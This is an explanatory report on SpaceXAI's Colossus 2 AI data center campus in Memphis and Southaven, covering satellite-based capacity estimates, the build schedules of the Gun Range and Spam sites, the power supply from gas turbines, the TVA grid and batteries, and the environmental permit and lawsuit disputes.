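A row of cooling units can be complete before the cooling works. Workers must first flush the pipes, because debris can block the narrow channels in the metal plates that carry heat away from the chips. They then fill the system with coolant and check for leaks. The equipment looks the same from above before and after this work.

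Electricians switch on the power one section at a time and often test it with load banks, large electric heaters that stand in for the missing computers. A thermal image, which records heat instead of light, may therefore show a warm building with no working chips.

The network is the hardest stage to follow because satellites wouldn't detect a shortage of optical links or network equipment. In September the Russian technology site iXBT reported that SpaceX could add chips to Colossus 2 in blocks of 110,000, and that these parts had become the main constraint. A shortage of either would delay Gun Range more than Spam.

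During testing, engineers run the chips hard for hours or days to expose the ones that fail early, then try jobs on larger and larger groups of racks. If one chip in a hundred needs repair, a site with 220,000 chips needs 2,200 repairs.

Customers provide some evidence of the final stage, since they will notice if the computing power they rent isn't available. According to a source listed by Epoch AI, Anthropic would use Colossus 2 from June 2026, the month Epoch's estimate for the campus roughly doubled. But customers seldom say which building they are using.

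### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI is the main public check on SpaceX's claims. SemiAnalysis also works from satellite images, but it sells its data center model to companies. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists (a science policy group), makes this comparison and adds that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. Readers can therefore repeat Epoch's arithmetic but have to trust its analysts to recognize the equipment.

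Epoch AI's analysts use free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 to work out when land was cleared and roofs went up. These images are frequent but too coarse for counting fans, which requires a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or finer, so the analysts also buy existing images or order new ones from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. They sometimes add drone video and thermal images, which help them determine when a data center is operating.

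Rows of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. They matter especially at Spam because the building already exists, so the equipment around it will be the main outward sign of progress.

Because a site can run only as many chips as it can cool, Epoch works back from the cooling equipment. It first estimates what each cooling unit can handle from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it occupies. The estimate rests on specifications for hundreds of products. Epoch then calculates:

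IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

Colossus 2 uses both chillers, which cool water with compressors, and dry coolers, which only blow outside air across pipes of warm liquid. Dry coolers therefore use less electricity than chillers, but they lose capacity in hot weather. If the new sites also use dry coolers, SpaceXAI could start some chips in winter before all the planned cooling is in place.

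#### The 121 chillers

In its entry for 8 September 2025, Epoch counted 121 chillers at the first building, Macrohard, and estimated that they could support 200 MW. That works out to about 1.65 MW of computing equipment per chiller. If the cooling overhead was 1.1, a value assumed here only for illustration, each chiller would have to remove about 1.8 MW of heat:

121 × 1.8 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 200 MW

Epoch later checked the result against SpaceX's share-offering document, from which it calculated that the first cluster had 239 MW of IT power. The chillers seen in September would have covered 84% of that. Epoch considers the two figures consistent, and SpaceXAI may have added cooling before the cluster started in October.

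By June 2026 Epoch had three figures to compare. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, while the chip numbers in SpaceX's document implied 946 MW. The cooling and turbine figures were 10% and 5% lower than the chip figure, well within the method's error. Epoch published the 946 MW figure, which is in effect the company's own number after an outside check, not an independent measurement.

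#### Where the method can go wrong

The amount of heat a cooling unit removes can vary widely depending on how its owner runs it. Epoch's researchers told TechSpot that fan speed alone can change the estimate by as much as a factor of two. For the 121 chillers, that would give a range of 100 to 400 MW.

Actual errors seem to be smaller. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare with, its cooling model gave 77% to 118% of the reference value. Epoch had tuned the model on the same reference data, so this range somewhat understates the model's error. In two cases Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity and found its estimates nearly perfect. One was a Google building in Omaha, where the model gave 210.5 MW and the water flow in a permit implies about 212 MW. That building uses evaporative cooling towers, so the match is only weak evidence that the model is accurate for the air-cooled equipment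 at Colossus 2.

Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch once applied its cooling-tower model to the fans of air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. It got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Dates are harder to estimate than capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* counts the first building as operational from April 2024 because the roof had been finished for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. In April 2025, after an image showed no obvious construction, Epoch became confident that the second building was operating, but it dates the start of operation to November 2024.

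No data hall was standing at Gun Range on 14 September, so if opening takes six months after the roof is on, the site would open in mid-March 2027 at the earliest. SpaceXAI works faster than that, but the example shows how much an outsider's estimate of an opening date can depend on assumptions about the builder.

Epoch AI's figures can also be months old. The newest high-resolution image behind its August page on Colossus 2 dated from 23 June, and on 6 November Epoch was still listing the June total as current. An unchanged total for Gun Range at New Year therefore wouldn't prove that the site is idle. Epoch defines operational capacity as the power a site can already draw, so a site can have operational capacity before its chips are doing any work.

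### How earlier dates held up

In January 2026, ServerNews countered Musk's claim of a gigawatt with an estimate of 350 MW of cooling. Even if the true figure was twice that, it was only 700 MW, so the images were accurate enough to rule out the claim. Epoch's image of 13 January also showed where the gigawatt would come from, with one array of dry coolers almost complete and two more that seemed to be under construction.

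Other promises about the campus can be checked in the same way, although several of the outcomes are estimates:

| Promise | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025: first chips online "in a few weeks" | Running by about 19 October 2025 | About two months |
| January 2026: Macrohardrr in operation in February | Probably running by mid-June | Up to three and a half months |
| January 2026: 1 GW | Very likely reached by mid-June, including cooling | About five months |
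| SpaceX's share-offering document: at least 220,000 more GB300s | In place by about 15 June 2026 | None, according to Epoch |
| September 2026: 220,000 more GB300s the following week | Apparently missing from Epoch's total on 27 November | At least eight weeks, if Epoch is right |

In July 2025, Musk wrote that the first batch of 550,000 chips would "start going online" within weeks, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, so he didn't promise that all of them would be online by then. By his own count, the campus reached 550,000 about 14 months later.

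SpaceX kept only one promise in the table on time. It made that promise in a securities filing, where false statements can have legal consequences, while Musk gave the dates for Gun Range and Spam in posts on X. One case is too few to establish a pattern, and Epoch relied partly on the filing to conclude that SpaceX had met the target.

#### The build times

SpaceXAI still builds unusually fast. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (January 2026) reported that the large sites in Epoch's database take between just over one year and 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) lists 122 days for the 300 MW Colossus 1 and six months for the first 200 MW at Colossus 2.

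The 122 days covered only Colossus 1's first 100,000 chips, and xAI took another 92 days to double that number. At Colossus 2, the six months run roughly from the purchase of the warehouse to the installation of the cooling. Epoch estimates that the chips weren't running until almost seven and a half months after the purchase.

Minihard is the most useful precedent for Gun Range because it is also a new building. Its frame started going up in March 2026, and in August Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to reach 450–500 MW after about five months. By November, Knuhtsen and colleagues described construction as finished in about that time. But Musk's September count of 550,000 chips seems to include none of Minihard's, which were due to start the following week. Even if they started on schedule, it took more than six months to get from the first steel to working chips. If Epoch's November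 total is right, it has taken more than eight months.

EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives SpaceX's own figure for its nameplate computing capacity on 30 September. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves more capacity than 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 would need, but less than 770,000 would. Some of Minihard's chips may therefore have been in place, though a nameplate figure doesn't show that they were working.

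So the "five months" for Minihard refers to constructing the building, and the four months that Knuhtsen and colleagues expect for Gun Range probably does too. Installing and testing the chips could then take weeks or months more.

Macrohard gives a rough idea of how long a site takes to start running once its cooling is in place. SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers there on 22 August 2025, and according to Epoch, the cluster was running by 19 October, 58 days later. With the same gap, Gun Range would have needed its cooling by 3 October to open on time, 19 days after SemiAnalysis found no data hall standing. To be running by 31 December, it would have needed its cooling by 3 November. The gap may be shorter now that the crews have had practice, and the delay at Macrohard may have come from the turbines instead of the chips.

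#### Whether to trust the schedule

The case for the schedule is that SpaceXAI has repeatedly done in months what takes other companies years. Outside forecasters have also sometimes been too cautious, as Epoch apparently was about Minihard's building. And SpaceXAI is repeating a design it knows, in blocks of 110,000 chips, next to buildings where its crews already work.

The company also has strong reasons to hurry. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, it can charge unusually high prices because it delivers large amounts of computing power within three to five months. EconoTimes, citing Business Insider, reports that an internal email in early October offered employees a 20% premium for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven. Assignments starting then would end in the second half of November, shortly before Gun Range was due. The offer shows that SpaceX was making a serious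 effort, but it may also mean the sites were short of workers.

xAI planned to have a million GPUs in Memphis by 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. That target now looks less far-fetched, because Colossus 1 and the three older buildings at Colossus 2 would together hold exactly that many. SpaceXAI could therefore reach it without either of the new sites.

The main reason for doubt is the unfinished work at Minihard. If most of its chips weren't running in late November, SpaceXAI has to start as many as 640,000 chips across three sites in about five weeks. The same specialists may have to find faults at all three sites, and the switch to rocket engineers could also slow the work at first. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who believe in the plan, write that SpaceX now builds so quickly that it often identifies the power supply "mid-flight". A completed data hall could therefore still lack electricity.

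Musk mostly missed his earlier dates by two to five months, but the capacity did come online. Gun Range and Spam are more likely to open with a similar delay than either to open on schedule or to fail outright.

### Where the two sites stood in early December

Gun Range almost certainly didn't open in full by the end of November. Epoch AI's figure for the campus, dated 27 November, is 1,246 MW, which would leave no power for Gun Range after supplying the 550,000 chips already there in September. The figure can't rule out a start in the last three days of the month, but 220,000 chips are very unlikely to have gone from nothing to full operation that quickly, and SpaceX would have had good reason to announce it.

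Musk's forecast on 6 December that the campus would roughly double within about 30 days suggests the same thing, but it doesn't give a separate opening date for either site.

Musk's remark that, with some luck, 220,000 chips might arrive in late December is older and shouldn't count as an update. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 dates it to Thursday, 24 September, in *马斯克豪言：SpaceX数据中心GPU数量到年底翻一倍*. Wallstreetcn dates the same post to 25 September, probably because of the time difference. The remark shows that the last batch, apparently meant for Spam, was uncertain from the beginning.

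Epoch's November update reportedly projects early February 2027 for Gun Range and early March for Spam:

| Site | Musk's date | Status on 6 December 2026 | Epoch's reported projection | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun Range | End of November 2026 | No evidence of operation | Early February 2027 | Nine to ten weeks |
| Spam | December 2026 | Not yet due, no evidence of operation | Early March 2027 | About nine weeks |

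Early February would be about five months after the city approved Gun Range's design, so even Epoch's slower schedule would require exceptionally fast work. SemiAnalysis's four months for the buildings, plus a month or two for the chips, gives a similar timeline. Epoch's dates may be for sites that are only half full.

### What would count as done on 31 December

No single public source is likely to prove that 220,000 chips are working at Gun Range and 200,000 at Spam, but several together could:

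1. SpaceX gives the number of working chips at each site. "Online", "launched" or a photo of the first racks is not enough, and neither is one finished block of 110,000.
2. Images from late December show completed cooling and power equipment at both sites, with thermal images showing heat from all the data halls.
3. Epoch marks both sites as operational. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists each change by date, but a higher total for Colossus 2 could come from Minihard alone, so the entry has to identify the buildings.
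4. SpaceX or a customer describes work running there, ideally a training job across Gun Range and regular user requests at Spam.
5. SpaceX's nameplate capacity for 31 December is at least 0.84 GW above the 1.7 GW it reported for September, or about 1.3 GW above if Minihard's chips weren't in the earlier figure. SpaceX probably won't publish that number until early 2027.

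## Where the electricity comes from

Until the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 ran almost entirely on gas turbines in Southaven. SpaceXAI has now added a very large set of batteries and a connection to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies Memphis. This is probably enough to start Gun Range and Spam. Running the whole campus at full load will get harder in July 2027, when SpaceXAI has to remove its temporary turbines.

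### The Southaven gas plant

Most data centers buy their electricity from a utility. Gaffney writes in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that the local grid couldn't supply enough on SpaceXAI's timeline, so the company brought in its own generators. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centers can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, waiting a month for 1 GW of grid power would cost up to $1 billion.

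The plant began with the seven turbines listed in Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway to Elon Musk's 1-gigawatt 'AI factory' goal*. It then grew quickly:

| Date | Turbines | Nameplate capacity | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 | 245 MW | SemiAnalysis |
| February 2026 | 27 | About 495 MW | SemiAnalysis |
| July 2026 | 69 | More than 1,200 MW | SemiAnalysis |
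| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | Gaffney |
| Planned permanent plant | 41 | About 1,200 MW | The draft permit |

The two July figures agree on the number of turbines but differ by almost 600 MW in capacity. Mississippi regulators also counted 69 turbines, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Gaffney's total would require the 42 turbines added after February to average about 30 MW each. A total of 1,200 MW would require an average of only 17 MW, close to the 16 MW units the company used at Colossus 1. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give only a lower limit, so the true capacity could be anywhere between the two figures.

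All 69 turbines are temporary. Portable turbines arrive largely assembled, often on trailers, and crews only have to connect them to a gas pipe and power cables. Mississippi exempts such units from air permits for one year, and opponents are fighting the exemption in court. A permanent turbine sits on a foundation and needs its permit first. This takes longer, but the permit gives the operator a right to keep running the turbine.

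In July 2026, SpaceXAI agreed with the regulator MDEQ to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, Strebig reported. The permanent plant is to replace them. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, opposed the plant's draft permit in a comment that describes 41 turbines with a combined capacity of about 1,200 MW. The state approved the plant, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash*. Nashville Scene reported that the company was still building it in August.

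Replacing the temporary fleet with the permanent plant may leave the campus with much less power. If the temporary fleet has a capacity of 1,775 MW, the change cuts the supply of gas-fired power by about 30%. If it has only 1,200 MW, the supply stays about the same.

It is unclear who owns the turbines. MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that received the Gun Range land, owns the plant site and is the company named in the permit. But the turbines could be rented, as portable units often are, in which case the rental company could send them to another customer once the contract ends.

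### Power from the grid

Until recently, the grid supplied little of the electricity. In November 2024 TVA approved 150 MW for the first Colossus, delivered through the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) (Saad, 2024). Two months later MLGW's chief, Doug McGowan, told Mathews (2025) that his staff were "dealing with the physical realities of what our utility system can provide". By August 2026 MLGW was supplying less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and the Tulane Road campus combined, according to a Commercial Appeal report cited by Voltgrid News. If Colossus 1 uses most of its 150 MW, very little of that power reaches Colossus 2.

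The larger supply comes directly from TVA. On 20 August its board voted on several items, including one described only as "Approved Load Greater than 100 megawatts", according to TVA (2026). The Commercial Appeal identified the customer as MZX Tech. The board did not disclose the amount or the terms.

TVA has special rules for customers that need more than 100 MW, as Techstrong.it explains, so the 100 MW figure in the approval most likely refers to that category rather than the amount approved. The approval is therefore compatible with 1 GW but isn't evidence for it.

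On 29 November, Musk posted that the new TVA link would supply almost 1 GW at "half a megavolt", or 500 kilovolts. TVA then welcomed SpaceX in a post on X, quoted in Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* also describes the two as officially linked. These sources confirm the connection, but the figure for the size of the supply still comes only from Musk.

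The 1 GW figure is physically plausible, because carrying that much power at 500 kilovolts takes about 1,150 amperes in each of a line's three conductors, which is routine for lines of this class. But a line's capacity doesn't establish how much power TVA has agreed to deliver or whether enough power plants are available to supply it. TVA is building 4,120 MW of new generating capacity, and Colossus 2 could use almost a quarter of that.

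| Date | Supply | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | TVA power for Colossus 1 through MLGW | 150 MW | Approved |
| August 2026 | Direct TVA service for MZX Tech | More than 100 MW | Approved, exact amount undisclosed |
| September 2026 | Two new substations in Memphis | 150 MW for one, not stated for the other | Announced by SpaceXAI |
| November 2026 | TVA link at 500 kilovolts | Almost 1,000 MW | Connection confirmed by TVA, amount stated only by Musk |

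SpaceXAI is spending $55 million on the substations, according to iXBT. They may carry power that TVA or MLGW has already approved, so adding up the table's rows would probably count some of it twice.

TVA expects customers this large to pay for the equipment they need, and SpaceXAI is building the lines and transformers for its own connection. TVA also times service to these customers according to the generating capacity and grid expansion it has available, so SpaceXAI's supply may grow in steps, with less than a gigawatt in the first months.

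TVA may also be able to interrupt the campus's grid supply. In 2024 the utility required xAI to develop a program for using less power during peak demand (LPM, 2024). *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* (Hardiman) quotes a source as saying that the company planned to cut its use to zero whenever the grid was under stress. It isn't public whether the new agreement has a similar clause. If it does, the campus could lose grid power on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, when regional demand peaks.

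### What the batteries do

SemiAnalysis counts 1,377 Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries about the size of a shipping container, at Colossus 2. Each can store about 4.3 megawatt-hours, for a total of about 5.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh). One GWh is the energy that a 1 GW plant produces in an hour.

The installation has grown fast. A satellite image from July showed 720 units, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub*. In September SpaceX put the capacity at 3.3 GWh, which would be about 770 units of the same average size. In early November Knuhtsen and colleagues described the 5.9 GWh as "already being installed", so some units may not be working yet.

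SpaceX says 3.3 GWh could power all of Memphis for two hours, which implies the city uses about 1.65 GW. With every planned chip running, Colossus 2 would need nearly twice as much.

The batteries at Colossus 2 only store electricity from turbines or the grid, and they return it minus a loss of perhaps 10–15%.

The first use of the batteries is to smooth out rapid changes in power demand. The chips in a training run all pause to exchange results, so their power use can drop and jump back within a second. Suppose the chips at Gun Range, which need 440 MW of server power, drew only half of that for half a second in every cycle. A gas turbine is a heavy spinning machine and cannot adjust its output that quickly. It would speed up each time the load fell and slow down each time the load returned, and large enough swings would trip its safety equipment. A battery reacts within milliseconds, absorbing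 power during the pause and releasing it afterward.

This takes little storage. In the example, 220 MW for half a second comes to about 31 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of what one Megapack holds. Smoothing depends mainly on how much power the batteries can absorb or deliver at once. Large batteries usually take two to four hours to empty at full output, so 5.9 GWh of storage would deliver roughly 1.5–3 GW, far more than these swings require.

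Batteries can also keep the campus running when other power sources fail briefly. If every other source stopped while the campus was drawing 3 GW, the batteries' 5.9 GWh would last about two hours, provided they could deliver energy at that rate. If one 30 MW turbine failed, they could replace its output for more than a week.

The grid also needs protection from the campus. In 2024, about 60 data centers in Virginia disconnected at nearly the same moment, according to ThinkTennessee (2026), a policy research group. Demand fell by 1,500 MW, and grid operators had to rebalance supply to prevent outages. Colossus 2 will soon be able to cause a drop of that size on its own, though TVA would lose only the part of the demand that TVA supplies. This risk is probably why TVA mentioned the batteries in its welcome.

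The third use is to charge the batteries at night, when turbines run better and other customers use less electricity, and discharge them in the afternoon. Only this use needs thousands of Megapacks, and it matters most for the power budget after July 2027.

### Can the sites start in December 2026?

Counting the temporary turbines and the TVA link at 950 MW, SpaceXAI would have between 2.15 and 2.7 GW. Any permanent turbines already running would add to this. Cold December weather also helps, because turbines produce more and cooling takes less electricity.

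The needs in the table are IT power multiplied by 1.10 to 1.15, the allowance for cooling and electrical losses that SemiAnalysis uses.

| What is running | IT power | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| The campus on 27 November, by Epoch AI's reported estimate | 1.25 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Plus both new sites, about half full | 1.8 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Plus both new sites, full | 2.2 GW | 2.4–2.5 GW |
| All 1.19 million planned chips, including Minihard's | 2.7 GW | 3.0–3.1 GW |

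Even at the low estimate, the supply can power two half-full sites, and at the high estimate it can power two full ones as long as Minihard stays mostly empty. Under either estimate, SpaceXAI also needs part of the permanent plant to run every planned chip at full load.

Without the TVA link, the campus would have at most about 350 MW to spare, enough for one block of 110,000 chips, and on the low estimate it would have none. The low estimate is hard to reconcile with Epoch's November figure, which implies that the campus would have needed about 1.4 GW at full load just before Musk announced the connection. Either the plant had grown beyond 1.2 GW or many of the chips weren't running at full power.

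A lack of electricity is therefore unlikely to stop Gun Range and Spam from starting. A bigger risk is that one of them starts with power for only some of its racks. Gun Range has the advantage of being across the road from the gas plant. Nobody has said publicly which buildings the TVA power is for.

### Can they run at full load in late 2027?

The campus must run without the temporary turbines after July 2027. SemiAnalysis calculated a power budget for that period and found a shortfall of about 300 MW. The budget is based on 2.5 GW of computing, slightly less than the 2.7 GW that all the planned chips would need.

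| Step | Power |
|---|---|
| Computing at Colossus 2 | 2,500 MW |
| Supply assumed from the grid | 1,200 MW |
| Computing left for the gas plant | 1,300 MW |
| The same with cooling and losses (PUE of 1.10–1.15) | 1,430–1,495 MW |
| Nameplate capacity of the permanent turbines | 1,240 MW |
| Their output in hot weather, if they lose 5–10% | 1,116–1,178 MW |
| Shortfall | 252–379 MW |

The 5–10% loss is an illustrative value that gives roughly SemiAnalysis's result. Turbines produce less power in hot weather because hot air is thinner, so they have less air to burn the gas in. On a very hot Mississippi afternoon, the loss could exceed 10% unless the plant cools the incoming air. The deadline also falls in midsummer, when the data centers need the most cooling.

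The estimate of 300 MW is probably on the low side. It adds cooling and losses only to the 1,300 MW of computing that runs on gas, as if the grid's 1,200 MW could all go to computers. Cooling for the rest of the campus has to come from somewhere too. Correcting this, and then replacing two other optimistic assumptions, makes the gap much larger:

| Assumptions | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's budget | About 300 MW |
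| Cooling and losses counted for all 2,500 MW | 370–560 MW |
| All planned chips installed as well (2,700 MW) | 590–790 MW |
| Grid supply of 950 MW as well, in line with Musk's figure | 840–1,040 MW |

In the last case, the shortage would roughly equal the combined IT power of Gun Range and Spam. None of the rows includes an allowance for turbines under repair. If four of the 41 were out of service, the campus would lose about another 110 MW.

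But lower use of the chips would reduce the shortfall. At 80% use, the top of Epoch AI's range for the average, the 2,500 MW of computing given by SemiAnalysis would need 2,200–2,300 MW including cooling. The grid and the gas plant could just about deliver that even in hot weather, so power would fall short only at busy times.

SemiAnalysis sells data on data centers and power equipment to investors and to companies that build or supply them. It advertises these products throughout its articles about SpaceX, and dramatic stories about power help sales. But the firm has argued since August that SpaceX's plans are realistic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem with them.

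### How SpaceXAI could close the gap

The batteries are the obvious candidate. At a shortfall of 300 MW, 5.9 GWh would last about 20 hours:

5,900 MWh ÷ 300 MW ≈ 20 hours

But the batteries would then have to recharge. If the chips ran at full load around the clock, there would be no spare power for recharging, because the gas plant would be 190–255 MW short even on a cool night. The batteries would run out within a day or so and stay empty. They solve the problem only if the campus regularly uses less power than it can produce, which is likely at average loads but not during a training run that keeps the chips busy for weeks.

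The batteries would drain faster if TVA interrupted the campus's supply. If the campus lost 1,200 MW of grid power on a day when it was already 300 MW short, they would last just under four hours.

The other remedies would add supply or reduce demand:

| Remedy | What 300 MW would take | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| More grid power | 1,500 MW from the grid instead of 1,200 MW | TVA has the power to spare and the lines are ready |
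| More permanent turbines | About 11 more, allowing for heat | The state issues another permit and the turbines arrive in time |
| Keeping some temporary turbines | 12–17 of the 69 | MDEQ changes the July 2027 deadline or permits these units |
| Using less power | About 10–11% less across the campus | SpaceXAI and its customers accept slower computing |

Knuhtsen and colleagues also discuss relocating mobile turbines. Moving them to another SpaceX site would help that site but leave the gap at Colossus 2 unchanged. The turbines may well be needed elsewhere, because SemiAnalysis finds that Musk's companies control a little over 8 GW of power for more than 9 GW of planned data centers.

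SpaceXAI has a strong financial incentive to look for more electricity. Cleanview estimates that 300 MW of data center capacity could bring in $3–3.6 billion a year. At the prices Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to charge, the same capacity would bring in $9–15 billion a year. That would pay for many turbines, but it wouldn't guarantee a permit or a place in TVA's plans by July.

SpaceXAI could use less power without anyone's permission. On hot days, it could switch off about 117,000 chips, slightly more than half of Gun Range. A better option would be to reduce the power of every chip on the campus by a tenth. Chips are least efficient near their maximum power, so they would lose less than a tenth of their speed. Both new sites could then keep running through the summer, though below full load.

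## Permits, penalties and lawsuits

No court or regulator appears to have stopped work at Gun Range or Spam as of 6 December 2026. The disputes over SpaceXAI's gas turbines could still limit how many chips the campus can run. The other cases are more likely to cost the company money than to delay its work.

| Dispute | Status on 6 December 2026 | Possible effect on the new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Construction without stormwater permits | State seeks penalties, no settlement announced | A small cost, or a pause in groundwork |
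| NAACP lawsuit over the temporary turbines | Going ahead, no injunction reported | Loss of much of the power supply |
| Challenge to the permit for 41 permanent turbines | Permit upheld in November | Too little power after July 2027 |
| Residents' lawsuit over noise | No outcome reported | Damages, or limits on the generators |

### Building before the stormwater permit

Rain can wash debris and chemicals off a construction site and into streams, so Mississippi requires builders to get a stormwater permit before they start. SpaceXAI's affiliate MZX Tech applied for permits earlier in 2026. At a meeting on 15 July, MDEQ learned that the company had already begun work affecting about 30 acres, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (Rozier, 2026).

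MDEQ staff inspected the land the next day. On 10 August the agency sent MZX Tech two notices of violation and threatened the maximum penalty of $25,000 for each day that construction continued without permits. SpaceX told investors on 22 October that the penalties could reach $6.1 million. The alleged violations cover three Southaven sites, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX facing $6.1 million in penalties for potential environmental violations*.

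Gun Range is almost certainly one of the three. The inspectors visited a former Southaven training facility beside Horn Lake Creek, which matches the old police and fire training center. They found unprotected storm drains and inadequate dust controls there.

Another is Macrohardrr, at 2400 Stateline Road. Work there seemed to have started around the beginning of 2026, although the property's last construction stormwater permit had expired in 2023.

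Rozier doesn't name the third site. It may be the power plant, which is also on the company's land in Southaven. It could also be Spam, but that's less likely because Mississippi's permit for large construction sites applies to projects that disturb at least five acres, and converting a warehouse may disturb less.

MDEQ would not confirm or explain the $6.1 million. At $25,000 a day, it corresponds to 244 days of violations across the three sites. Macrohardrr alone could account for about 195 of those days, from the start of January to the July inspection.

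SpaceXAI's filing did not contest the allegations. The company wrote that it was cooperating and wanted to resolve everything "through a single agreed order", a negotiated settlement in which a company usually pays a penalty and promises to fix the problems. *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) also describes these talks, which do not seem to have produced a settlement yet.

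The inspection also shows that work at Gun Range started by mid-July, at least six weeks before the city approved the design. Four months of construction from then would have ended in mid-November, so the schedule was less unrealistic than the approval date suggests. But there was still no data hall in mid-September, so the early work was probably ground preparation.

MDEQ could try to halt groundwork until the company protects the drains, but a halt would have hurt the company much more in July than it would now. The agency also has a policy of helping builders move quickly. *Environmental Regulations Associated with Data Center Activities* (2025), MDEQ's guide for developers, promises priority for new construction and states that most permits have no application fee.

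### Does a turbine on a trailer need an air permit?

Under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, a company needs a permit before it builds a large stationary source, such as a power plant, and has to install the best available pollution controls, while mobile sources, including vehicles and some portable engines, mostly have to meet standards that apply when the engine is made.

Each state writes its own plan for carrying out the act. The plan must be at least as strict as the federal rules, and once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it, federal courts can enforce it. The NAACP's lawyers describe this arrangement in their brief for an injunction, published by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the organization. Because of this arrangement, a federal judge can rule on turbines that a Mississippi agency allowed.

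In July 2025, MDEQ told xAI that its turbines in Southaven would not need permits. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the agency considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. Hardiman reported that the exemption was meant to cover the period until xAI had permanent generators.

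The NAACP argues that dozens of turbines feeding one data center are a power plant, whether or not they are mounted on trailers. The EPA had already ruled in January 2026 that such turbines need permits before they run. Nearly two weeks later, a thermal drone camera filmed unpermitted turbines running in Southaven, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

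#### The lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. Their complaint covers 27 turbines (495 MW in total) that the companies installed between August and December 2025. The plaintiffs want the court to shut down the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

On 6 May they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. A lawyer quoted by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which also represents the NAACP, said xAI had by then responded to months of warnings by installing six more turbines.

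In June the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and have it dismissed. In a supporting declaration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work, Gaffney reports. xAI later told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

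In July the Justice Department added that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin also backed the motion. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes this as correcting an apparent mistake. The EPA was now backing an attempt to end a lawsuit that relied on much the same reading of the law as the agency's own January ruling.

The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that the government appealed on 18 September, before the trial judge, Debra Brown, had ruled on its request. The appeals court refused to pause the case, and on 19 October Brown decided that the EPA administrator could join it but that the government could not end it on its own. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the act that would let the government do so, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities'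 day in court* (2026).

xAI's own motion to dismiss failed on 30 October. The company had argued that it relied on MDEQ's advice, that the turbines were mobile sources and that the Constitution doesn't allow private groups to bring such suits. Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but she wrote that the court didn't have to follow it. Under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, she found, the plant is not a mobile source.

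The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law. It does reject the company's main defense, and the NAACP may find it easier to win on the remaining questions. MDEQ told Rozier that the decision doesn't bind it, because the agency is not a party to the case and the litigation could still go to appeal. The state therefore seems unlikely to withdraw the exemption on its own.

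#### The permanent plant and the July 2027 deadline

MDEQ issued the permit for the 41 permanent turbines in March 2026. About 20 turbines were already powering Colossus 2 at the time, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

The NAACP and two local groups appealed on 9 April, arguing that the permit breaks the law and endangers families in North Mississippi and South Memphis (NAACP, 2026). The state's permit board heard the appeal on 9 and 10 November and upheld the permit (Ireland, 2026). The board was reviewing its own earlier decision, and the Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* describes the regulator as ruling "in favor of itself". The opponents can normally appeal such a decision to a state court, which is independent of the agency.

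The July 2027 deadline for the temporary turbines comes from SpaceXAI's agreement with MDEQ, not from this permit. The date is probably based on the 12-month limit, since the newest of the 69 turbines regulators counted in July 2026 would reach 12 months then.

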